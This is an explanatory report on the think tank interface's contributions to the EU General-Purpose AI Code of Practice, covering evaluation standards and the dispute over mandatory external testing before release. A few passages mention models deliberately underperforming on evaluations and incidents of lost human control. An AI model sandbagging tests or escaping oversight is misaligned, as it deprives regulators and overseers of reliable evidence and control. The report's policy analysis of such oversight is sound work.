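# interface and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024–2025

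## What was the Code of Practice, and what part did interface take in the drafting?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Thirteen independent experts drafted the text between September 2024 and July 2025, and about a thousand companies, researchers, civil society groups and officials had the chance to comment. The Berlin think tank interface was among the organisations that argued in public over its content.

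The think tank interface describes itself in its *About us* as an independent expert organisation for information technology and public policy. It was founded in 2008, turned to technology in 2015, and was called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024. It changed its name because its work had expanded from German to European policy and because it wanted a name that foreigners could pronounce. Its money comes from public institutions, charitable foundations, research organisations and, to a very limited extent, businesses. It says it accepts none from companies directly affected by the policies it addresses. AI governance is one of its five programmes, alongside cybersecurity, platform regulation, computer chips, and digital rights and surveillance. The AI programme also covers many subjects besides the code. Interface's *Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe* lists, for 2026, a brief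 on AI literacy in the workplace and a study of AI talent in Germany.

### Why the AI Act needed a code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules for general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025. Lawmakers had kept those rules broad. A provider, the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market, has to assess "systemic risks" and use "state-of-the-art" measures, but the Act does not specify what is enough. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, trace this to an old difficulty in regulating fast-moving technology, where precise rules go out of date before they apply and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU usually addresses this with technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, but these can take years, and the rules were due to apply after only one.

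A code of practice was the quicker route. Lacourt of the European Audiovisual Observatory explains that Article 56 of the Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating such codes. The AI Office is the European Commission body that also enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

The code is not legally binding, but it gives signatories a ready-made way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Providers that don't sign must prove by other means that they meet the Act's obligations, according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. The Act itself is binding, and it allows the Commission to demand information, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, the Commission's enforcement was to begin a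 year later, and providers of models already on the market had until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### Two tiers of duties, three chapters

The code follows a division in the Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, pass information to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the few models that pose systemic risk, which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

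Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, cite Recital 110 of the Act and give three kinds of examples of such risks: misuse of a model for cyber attacks, disinformation or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; malfunctions that lead to a loss of human control; and wider harm to democratic processes, public security or equality.

Regulators need a simpler test than that to decide which models fall into the upper tier, so the Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). This threshold measures the amount of computation used in training, not what the model can do. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

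The final code has three chapters. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures: three in the transparency chapter, five in the copyright chapter, and the remaining 32 in the safety and security chapter, which concerns the fewest companies.

The transparency chapter provides a standard form for meeting the documentation duty. A signatory fills in the model's architecture and size, its licence, its intended uses, where its training data came from and how much energy and computation it used. The signatory keeps the form current and stores the documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. It normally answers requests from downstream companies, which build their own products on the model, within 14 days. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

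No such exemption applies to copyright. Under the copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy, collect only lawfully accessible web material, obey rights holders' machine-readable opt-outs, take steps against infringing output and name a contact point for complaints. Following the chapter does not guarantee compliance with EU copyright law, which the courts decide. Article 53 also requires a public summary of training data, which is not part of the code. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the Commission issued a separate template for the summary in July 2025, along with guidelines on the key concepts.

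The safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier, and it is the one that interface's researcher wrote about most. It describes a cycle:

1. The provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will identify, assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It lists the risks that its model might pose and works out scenarios for each.
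3. It analyses them, using model evaluations among other methods, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin for capabilities that the tests may have missed.
5. If the risk is acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it adds safeguards, restricts or withdraws the model, and runs through the assessment again.

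The provider must complete a full round before it puts the model on the market, and report the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. After release it keeps monitoring, and some serious incidents have very short reporting deadlines, such as two days when critical infrastructure is affected. Because the provider sets the tiers and runs most of the tests, the drafters could hardly avoid asking how good those tests are and whether anyone outside the company should check them.

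### How the drafting worked

The AI Office organised the process and appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, who did the drafting. It chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, and sought a balance of countries and of men and women. They led four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk, with one each for risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker names the nine people who led the three risk groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

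An outside organisation could contribute to the drafting in several ways. Before the first draft was written, it could respond to a public consultation. It could then join the plenary, the full body of participants, and through it the working groups. Members attended the chairs' presentations of each draft, asked them questions, answered their polls and submitted written comments. An organisation without a place could still publish its views in the hope that the drafters would read them.

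The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs had based it on the consultation and on a workshop with model providers. The working groups met from 18 to 21 November and the plenary met on 22 November. Participants had until noon on 28 November to submit written comments in the form set out in the chairs' opening statement.

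The chairs received 354 written submissions and had a second draft ready on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes it as work in progress in which the chairs had mostly clarified points, added detail and tried to scale the demands to the provider's size. Participants could comment until 15 January 2025, partly through an online survey, and the working groups met again that week.

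The timetable then began to slip. The third draft, due in the week of 17 February, appeared on 11 March. It had a shorter structure, with two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for those whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission presented it as the start of the last round in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Comments closed on 30 March. The final version, promised for May, reached the Commission on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules applied. The Commission's announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), put the number of contributors at over 1,000.

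Those contributors did not all have the same access. Providers had a separate workshop before the first draft and further ones in the later rounds. The chairs did not announce plans for additional workshops with civil society and downstream industry until the third draft. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. They were campaigning for a stricter text, and Oueslati had co-written interface's March statement on the code, so they wrote as participants in the dispute. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute also joined other civil society organisations in criticising the final round for its focus on model providers.

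### What interface contributed

interface had worked on general-purpose models before the AI Act was final. In July 2023, still under the old name, Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, drew up a map of nine risks for policymakers. They sorted them into three groups:

- **Unreliability:** discrimination and stereotypes; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents. Developers cannot fully predict or control how their models behave.
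- **Misuse:** cyber crime; biosecurity threats; politically motivated misuse such as surveillance or disinformation.
- **Systemic risks:** concentration of economic power and growing inequality; a narrowing of values as a few developers build their own into widely used models; disruption where society adapts more slowly than the technology spreads.

The map's third label, systemic risk, has a different meaning in the AI Act. An engineered pathogen or a model that escapes control would clearly be a systemic risk under the Act, whereas Maham and Küspert file biological weapons under misuse and uncontrolled behaviour under unreliability. Their systemic risks come from the structure of the market and the speed of adoption, and testing a single model before its release would reveal little about either. The two meanings partly overlap, since Paskov and colleagues also count inequality among the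 Act's wider societal risks. Küspert later joined the AI Office as a policy officer for general-purpose AI, after negotiating the Act for the Commission, according to the Bennett School's *Sabrina Küspert*.

The public record on the code itself consists of three texts, all co-written by Lisa Soder, then a senior policy researcher at interface. In November 2024, she and three RAND researchers, Patricia Paskov, Lukas Berglund and Everett Smith, proposed a standing taskforce to set standards for model evaluations. On 20 March 2025, in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) called for the code to require independent assessments before a model's release. Oueslati worked at The Future Society, another AI policy organisation. On 17 July 2025, Soder and Ema Prović, an official at the AI Office, published a brief explaining the finished code and the difficulties of enforcing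 it.

These publications offer limited evidence about interface as an institution because of when they appeared and who published them. The November paper came out in the same month as the first draft and listed the working groups' chairs and participants among its main readers, but it was a RAND working paper that mentioned interface only as Soder's employer. The July brief came out a week after the final text. The March statement, which appeared nine days after the third draft and ten days before comments closed, is therefore the only piece on the code that interface itself published while the drafters were still at work.

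In a December 2024 overview of technology policy for the new Commission, interface (2024) called the evaluation of general-purpose AI an open question and urged the Commission to gather as much feedback as possible from researchers, civil society and industry. The overview's pages on AI do not mention the code by name, and interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications* lists no comment on the first or second draft.

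It is unknown whether interface also took part in the drafting itself. Web searches turned up no public record of a working-group seat, a written submission or press comments on the drafts, but they did not cover the EU and German lobby registers. Other organisations did leave public records. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, said in a summary of its year's work that it had joined the plenary. Soder's profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative mentions her posts at interface and RAND and a later move to the AI Office, but no role in the working groups. None of this rules out a seat, because with about a thousand stakeholders and 354 written submissions on the first draft, an organisation could easily have attended the meetings without leaving a public record.

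## How did interface's researcher want model evaluations to be made reliable?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No such protocols existed in 2024. On 21 November that year, Paskov and colleagues, including interface's Lisa Soder, proposed four requirements for a sound model evaluation and a permanent EU taskforce to turn these requirements into standards.

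RAND, the American research organisation where the other three authors were fellows, funded the working paper with gifts from its supporters and circulated it before formal peer review. The authors wrote partly for the code's drafters, but they do not discuss the measures in the first draft, which had come out a week before the paper. They had looked up some of their web sources in early September.

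interface's researcher starts from the growing importance of evaluation results. Companies use evaluations to decide whether a model needs more safeguards, and under the AI Act a bad result could lead the AI Office to intervene. But an evaluation gives only indirect evidence of what a model could or would do in the world, and a badly designed one can miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist.

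### Four requirements

Internal validity means that a result is true of the test situation and does not come from a flaw in the method. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which changing the wording or layout of benchmark questions substantially changed a model's score. Scores can also vary when the test stays the same, as one researcher found across ten runs of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The remedies are standard in experimental science and include large enough samples, tests of statistical significance and a random order of questions. Evaluators should also show that the test questions were not in the model's training data.

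An example, which is not from the paper, shows why sample size matters. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no success. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5% (0.95^60). A criminal who can keep trying will need 20 attempts on average to succeed.

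More attempts would not help if the test differed from real use in some important way. This is the problem of external validity, the extent to which a result predicts how the model behaves elsewhere. Meta, for example, tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content, but did not allow for users who remove the model's safeguards, which they can do cheaply by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). The authors conclude that the result is weak evidence of the real risk. They want evaluators to define the risk clearly, involve subject experts and use strong "elicitation". This means trying to bring out the most that a model can do, for instance through fine-tuning, better prompts or "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in several steps.

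The third requirement, reproducibility, is that someone who repeats the evaluation with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. The paper reported that the field had paid little attention to it. Evaluators would have to document their methods, hardware and software, and release their data and code securely, because published test questions can end up in later models' training data, which would damage internal validity. The paper allows for evaluations that cannot be reproducible, but says evaluators should justify each exception.

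Portability, the last of the four, means that different institutions can run the same evaluation on their own systems without rebuilding it. This is needed because, under the Act, the provider, the AI Office and independent experts working for it may all have to test a model. A few shared tools existed in 2024, including Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's testing software, but the authors considered them only a starting point.

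### A taskforce to keep the standards current

Paskov and colleagues argued that fixed standards could do harm by tying evaluators to outdated tests and discouraging them from inventing better ones. Tests can become outdated because new models sometimes gain abilities abruptly and benchmarks lose their value as their questions leak into training data. Paskov and colleagues proposed that a vetted group of independent researchers revise the standards regularly, for example every twelve months, or sooner after a formal warning of a new risk.

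The Act had already created two bodies that could house the taskforce, and the authors did not choose between them. One was the scientific panel of independent experts, whose tasks include helping develop evaluation methods. Its members must be independent of industry, so engineers from the AI companies could advise the taskforce only from outside. The other was the advisory forum, which admits industry experts and gives a permanent seat to the European standards body CEN. Because CEN cooperates formally with the International Organization for Standardization, the forum also offered a route to worldwide standards.

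They gave the taskforce three groups of duties:

- It would help the scientific panel to keep the list of systemic risks up to date, and describe experiments that could show whether a model poses each one.
- It would publish evaluation standards for providers, the AI Office and outside evaluators, and identify cases in which standards would not improve safety.
- It would approve outside evaluators, review their fitness periodically and audit the methods and results of evaluations, both before and after a model's release. The authors took as a model the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

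The auditing duty goes well beyond writing standards and has the weakest legal basis. In an appendix, the authors reproduce the scientific panel's tasks under Article 68 and mark only one, the development of evaluation tools and methods, as a task the taskforce could take over. The list does not include approving evaluators or auditing results. It is not exhaustive, so the Act may leave room for such work, but the taskforce would also have audited evaluations by the AI Office, which the panel exists to advise. The authors do not explain how that would work.

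The taskforce would also have needed a great deal of information from the companies. The authors suggested that the code could commit providers to supply documentation and access in proportion to the risk. The documentation would cover test scores, the model's answers, the elicitation methods and the hours staff had spent on each evaluation. Access would extend from ordinary use of the product to the model's internal workings, a version without safety measures, the ability to fine-tune the model, and the training data or a description of it.

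Because such access could expose trade secrets, the paper proposed technical interfaces that let outsiders examine a model without copying it, secure rooms on the company's premises, and legal duties of confidentiality. The taskforce would have decided how much access was sufficient, a power that providers would probably have resisted.

### How the authors thought it could fail

Paskov and colleagues name funding, misaligned incentives and industry capture as standard problems for a body like the taskforce, and discuss four others at more length. The taskforce might not find good enough people, because it could not match industry salaries and might have to exclude researchers with ties to companies. It might also be too slow because of its procedures for transparency, conflicts of interest and consensus. For these two problems, Paskov and colleagues recommend competitive pay, flexible hiring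 and letting the taskforce design its own procedures.

They offer no such remedy for the two ways the taskforce could make matters worse. Standards create extra work, which could keep new evaluators out of a field that is already short of them and leave less room for experiment. Standards could also create a false sense of security, which might go unnoticed because it is hard to measure whether they work.

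Partly for these reasons, the authors list other approaches that could accompany or replace the taskforce. Regulators could set rules for the harm AI systems cause instead of for test methods, or compel companies to disclose more about their own evaluations. Governments could fund shared testing facilities, open competitions to find new risks and methods, or rewards for people who report dangerous flaws. The authors do not compare these options with the taskforce on cost or likely results. They describe the evidence in the field as sparse and rest the proposal on four stated assumptions, one of which is that the benefits would exceed the costs.

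### What the code requires of an evaluation

The European Commission's first draft required evaluations of "high scientific rigour" but did not define the term, and the chairs asked participants how to put it into practice. Five weeks later, the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) defined rigour as high internal and external validity, with "appropriate levels of reproducibility and portability". Paskov and colleagues had used the same four terms and much of the same wording. The final text, in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, keeps three of the terms.

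| Requirement | Paskov and colleagues, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results "represent the truth in the evaluation setting" | Same phrase | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" |
| External validity | Results can serve "as a proxy for model behavior" outside the test | Same phrase, in British spelling | Evaluations are "suitably calibrated" for this use |
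| Reproducibility | Consistent results with "the same input data, computational methods, code" | Same phrase | Nearly the same, with "techniques" for "methods" |
| Portability | Others can "consistently and seamlessly implement and assess" evaluations | Same phrase | Not a requirement |

The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, but it does not show how the wording reached the draft. Paskov and colleagues cite earlier literature for their definitions of internal validity and reproducibility, and the drafters could have used the same works. Paskov and colleagues cite no source for their definition of portability, so that match is stronger evidence of a link to their paper. But thirteen people had commented on the paper before it came out, so its language was already circulating, and its authors may have borrowed phrases from discussions that the drafters also followed.

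The second draft added numerical targets that the paper does not contain. In a provider's Model Report, 75% of the evaluations were to show high internal and external validity, and the uncertainty of the results was to be given for all of them. Half of the evaluations for the highest risk tier were to be reproduced by other teams. For larger providers, a quarter of all evaluations were to be fully portable. The chairs dropped these targets in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final code has no such targets.

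The final code does not require portability either, though it keeps a trace of the idea by letting signatories cite their use of public tools and technical standards as evidence of reproducibility. RAND had already left portability out of a follow-up in May 2025, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*. The paper collects practices for the other three requirements, with particular attention to benchmarks and to human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

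The final code also sets detailed rules for signatories' evaluations. Signatories must elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluation teams need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, as well as enough computing power and time. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. The AI Office receives the results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Quick tests during development are exempt from these rules.

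Under the code, evaluation teams get much of the access that Paskov and colleagues wanted for their taskforce, and the AI Office gets much of the documentation. Whether those teams must include outsiders was a separate dispute. The code leaves more to the signatory's judgement than the taskforce would have done. It mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show internal validity but gives no number, so a signatory must decide whether 20 attempts at a dangerous task are enough. The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of systemic-risk models accept as best. Signatories must often go further and meet the "state of the art", the forefront of research and technology, but the code does not appoint an independent body to decide what qualifies.

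Published evaluations still varied in quality after the code came out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' reported practice with the code's elicitation rule. It notes that some tests of weapons-related knowledge used a "pass@5" score, which counts a success if any of five attempts succeeds. The model in the illustration above would score about 23% on this measure instead of 5%. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting format, includes case studies of three models whose documentation was incomplete or unclear. One resulting summary gives scores on five benchmarks but no metric for two of them. Two of the three models are small open models that the safety chapter would not cover, so the study is evidence of reporting habits, not of compliance with the code.

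### What exists in 2026

The EU's taskforce for general-purpose AI is made up of the companies being regulated, whereas Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024 a taskforce of independent researchers who would check those companies' work. The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which is open to companies that have signed the code, and most of them have joined. Its purpose is to promote a consistent reading of the code, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. In July 2026 the AI Office and members discussed how information on the real-world use of models could supplement evaluations done before release, as CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports.

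The scientific panel is closer to the proposal. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, and made evaluation methods one of their subjects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for two years. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who commented on the paper, is a member, but none of its four authors is. The panel can also respond to events. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, and about AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But on evaluation methods the panel's role is to advise, and the Commission's description of it does not include approving evaluators or auditing their results.

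The advisory forum, the other home the authors considered, has 174 members and can work in subgroups on particular themes. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* lists standardisation among the forum's subjects, and three European standards bodies have permanent seats.

The rules will change more slowly than Paskov and colleagues wanted. They had proposed revising the evaluation standards every year. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office has committed to reviewing the code at least every two years and can issue guidance in the meantime. The chairs of the safety chapter had also suggested a two-year cycle, with emergency updates in rare cases.

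## Should outside assessors have to test a model before its release?

A well-designed test can still mislead if the company running it wants a particular result. To prevent this, Soder and Oueslati called in their March 2025 statement for outside assessments before release. They describe an external assessment as an independent review of the provider's risk management and a series of tests, usually attempts to get harmful or unwanted output from the model. They wanted it to be mandatory, which would bind only the companies that sign, because the code is voluntary.

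In 2023 Soder co-wrote *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, which sets out six conditions for effective external scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. One of her co-authors, Markus Anderljung, later became vice-chair of the working group on governance, whose part of the drafts contained the rule on external assessment. This is not evidence that interface shaped the rule, which was in the code from the first draft.

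### What the three drafts required

The European Commission's first draft of the code, from November 2024, asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The draft had no exemptions and no procedure for finding an assessor. The chairs asked participants when outside testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, who would count as an appropriate evaluator, and how the code should allow for the industry's immaturity.

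Some participants replied that the rule should be stricter, and others that it should be voluntary. In the European Commission's second draft, the chairs limited the rule to certain risks. A signatory needed outside assessors for a risk unless it could show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market and it had the expertise and information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report. It could also reject the assessors' conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement in the report.

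The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made outside assessment the default again. From 2 November 2025, signatories would need independent assessors for every systemic risk they had identified in a model. The draft exempted models "safely derived" from another model and models at least as safe as one already on the market. To use the second exemption, a provider had to know the other model well, and its own model could not score higher on the relevant benchmarks or have additional capabilities.

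The third draft also kept an exception for providers that could not find a suitable assessor. They first had to use their best efforts to find one, for example through a public call open for at least two weeks. If that failed, they could still release the model, but had to allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether its risks were acceptable.

Much of what Soder and Oueslati demanded was therefore already in the draft. They do not describe the draft's rule or say which parts of it they would change. They write that they were facing "mounting opposition from industry representatives", and they mainly defend mandatory assessment, which the chairs could still have dropped in this last round of drafting.

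### Conflicts of interest

Soder and Oueslati first discuss the provider's incentives, comparing a company that relies on its own assessments to someone who writes a test and then grades their own answers. They add that assessors of general-purpose models can largely choose their own methods, which makes it easier to bias the outcome. This is a sound point even if no one is dishonest. For example, a company that has its model attempt a dangerous task 20 times is more likely to see no successes than one that has it try 60 times.

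Their historical examples are Enron, Wirecard and Boeing, but only Boeing fits the argument well. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. Enron and Wirecard, however, both had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who approved their accounts for years. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

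These two cases suggest that an outside assessor is of little use if it depends on the company for income. Many AI assessors are small organisations, so losing one large client could threaten their survival. Soder and Oueslati want the AI Office to vet assessors for independence, but do not discuss who should choose and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies contribute to a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million.

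### Comparison with other EU law

According to Soder and Oueslati, the EU requires external assessments "in all safety-critical industries". They ask how general-purpose AI models can be exempt if syringes and boilers need such assessments.

They consider the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a particularly close parallel. It requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, although the technology is sensitive and few auditors had experience with it. This is a good answer to the objection that the assessment industry is too young, but it is weaker support for testing before release, because the auditors examine services that are already running. The Act does require an assessment before a platform launches a feature that could critically affect the risks, but the platform carries it out itself.

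Product law is also more mixed than the statement suggests. Outside bodies check sterile syringes and larger boilers, but manufacturers can certify most machines and the lowest-risk medical devices themselves. The AI Act also allows self-assessment for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. EU law tends to require an outside body where the danger is greater or where manufacturers have no agreed standards to follow. Under the AI Act, for example, providers of certain biometric systems must use one if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications. The comparison works better on these narrower grounds, because models with systemic risk had potentially severe harms and no agreed standards for testing in 2025.

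None of these laws determines what the AI Act requires of general-purpose models. Article 55 does not expressly require providers to use outside evaluators. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted when the Code's first draft came out that the Act did not yet provide for external audits. Soder and Oueslati do not address the lack of an express requirement, which became one of industry's main arguments.

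### Benefits for smaller companies

Soder and Oueslati also argue that outside assessment would help European business. They expect Europe's advantage in AI to come from using models in industry, where it has good data and engineers, rather than from spending hundreds of billions to build the largest ones. A carmaker can usually demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up has to accept a large AI company's terms or do without the model. If no outside assessor has tested the model, the start-up takes on legal and reputational risks it cannot easily judge.

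The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, made a similar comparison in its response to the third draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, likened general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators can hold to a safety standard without separately certifying every car model that uses them.

Testing a model once at the source makes sense when thousands of products use it, but a downstream company would learn less from the code's assessments than the statement implies. The assessments concern systemic risks such as help with biological weapons, whereas a firm that builds a customer-service assistant mostly needs to know whether the model gives correct answers and protects personal data. The firm also might not see the results. In the European Commission's third draft, providers reported to the AI Office and had to publish information only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic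 risks.

The last argument concerns small model providers. Large companies can hire specialists in cybersecurity or disinformation, while smaller ones depend more on outside experts. Soder and Oueslati expect a mandatory rule to bring new assessors into the market and lower prices. They cite an estimate that AI assurance of all kinds will be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030.

The code could create only a small part of that demand. In the European Commission's final text, the chairs of the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Prices could also rise at first, because these providers would all need assessors from the same small pool. Small providers would gain later if the new assessors also worked for companies the rule doesn't cover.

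### Three recommendations and industry's objections

The statement ends with three recommendations:

1. The code should require third-party assessments by default and grant exemptions "only if no qualified assessor can be found within a four-week search".
2. The AI Office should build up a trusted network of independent assessors through active oversight and a clear accreditation scheme. The scheme would ensure competence, independence and integrity, and commercially sensitive details would stay protected.
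3. The AI Office and member states should support the market with competitions, grants and other funding. They should also consider setting up or expanding government testing bodies, following France's and Britain's AI security institutes and their American counterpart.

Industry opposed the first recommendation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued for the providers' position and asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. It proposed that the code merely encourage such assessment when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available.

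Its legal argument is that the Act does not prescribe a method of assessment and that recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing. The recital's wording supports this reading, but a provider that objects to the rule does not have to sign the code. The Commission now reads the Act differently from industry. In October 2026 it traced the role of external evaluators to Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to run its own evaluations of models under Article 92, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

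The lobby paper warned that mandatory assessments would use up limited resources for risk management without clear benefit. The law firm Slaughter and May (2025) reported that some industry bodies had called the external assessments "burdensome". Soder and Oueslati reply that the cost is minimal for the few companies that spend millions or billions on training. They give no figures, but the contributions that Koivula and Tlaie propose are similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

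Providers also worried about delay, telling the chairs that the rule could turn into a "de facto pre-approval regime" in which they would need an assessor's consent to release a model. The chairs answered in the second draft that the results were due only at release and that providers did not have to follow the assessors' recommendations. Soder and Oueslati do not discuss delay directly. Their four-week limit would keep the search short, but they set no limit for the assessment itself.

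Some participants also told the chairs they feared having to work with assessors who would not protect trade secrets. The third draft therefore let a provider turn down such an assessor, even if that left it with none. Soder and Oueslati expected accreditation to create enough trust for companies to share information. The lobby paper also called for less emphasis on "white- or grey-box" access, which lets assessors see some or all of a model's internal workings. Without such access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported that most outside evaluators still lacked it in April 2026, and that this limited the rigour of their tests and the confidence others could place in them.

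Finally, industry argued that there were too few qualified assessors and that the science was too young to show whether external tests were valid. Soder and Oueslati accept that the field is immature, which is why they allow the exemption, but they argue that new assessors will enter the market only if they can be certain of demand. More than 70 organisations attended a European Commission workshop on evaluations in December 2024, which shows considerable interest but not that they could test a frontier model. The argument about immature science applies equally to a provider's own tests, so it is a reason to be cautious about all results, not to prefer internal ones.

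### One release under three rules

An example shows how the statement, the third draft and the final code differ. Suppose a provider has sold a model in the EU since early 2025 and wants to release a new version with extra training in biology. The new version scores higher on tests related to biological weapons, but no higher on general ability or cyber attacks. The provider has identified both biological weapons and cyber attacks as systemic risks. Because of the extra training, the new version does not qualify for the third draft's exemption for safely derived models.

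| | Soder and Oueslati | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment for biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessment for cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | No, if the old version qualifies as a safe reference |
| What the outsiders do | Review risk management and test the model | Assess systemic risks, including by testing the model | Test the model |
| Search for an assessor | Four weeks | Best efforts, such as a public call of at least two weeks | Early efforts, such as a public call of 20 business days |
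| If the search fails | The provider is exempt | The provider allows for the added uncertainty | The provider allows for the added uncertainty |

The two versions of the rule differ on cyber attacks because the third draft compares whole models, while the final code compares them one risk at a time. The final code is also more lenient about what counts as similar, since a provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. But as an added safeguard, if the older model later turns out not to be a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

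The final code's search period of 20 business days matches the four weeks in interface's statement. The exemption cannot have come from the statement, since the second draft already had a version of it in December 2024. The longer period was new, and the final text gives no reason for it. The drafters may have taken it from Soder and Oueslati, from another participant or from elsewhere in their own text, where 20 business days is an example of enough time for an evaluation. The code gives the search period only as an example of a reasonable effort, whereas the statement makes it the condition for an exemption.

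If the provider in the example searched for 20 business days and then gave the assessors another 20, the two steps would take about eight weeks. The provider could avoid much of the delay by starting the search while still training the model, as the code encourages.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The final code lists three qualifications for outside evaluators: expertise in the risk and in testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect confidential business information. The second draft also listed sufficient independence from the provider, with safeguards such as a conflict-of-interest policy. The chairs dropped this qualification in the third draft, although the rule still refers to "independent" evaluators. The code therefore left the AI Office to deal with much of the conflict-of-interest problem that Enron illustrates.

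The AI Office took up the issue a year later, in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom providers engage under the code. At the workshop on 15 July, the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes a system for scoring evaluators' independence and qualifications. Evaluators should have the necessary expertise and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system, including its criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

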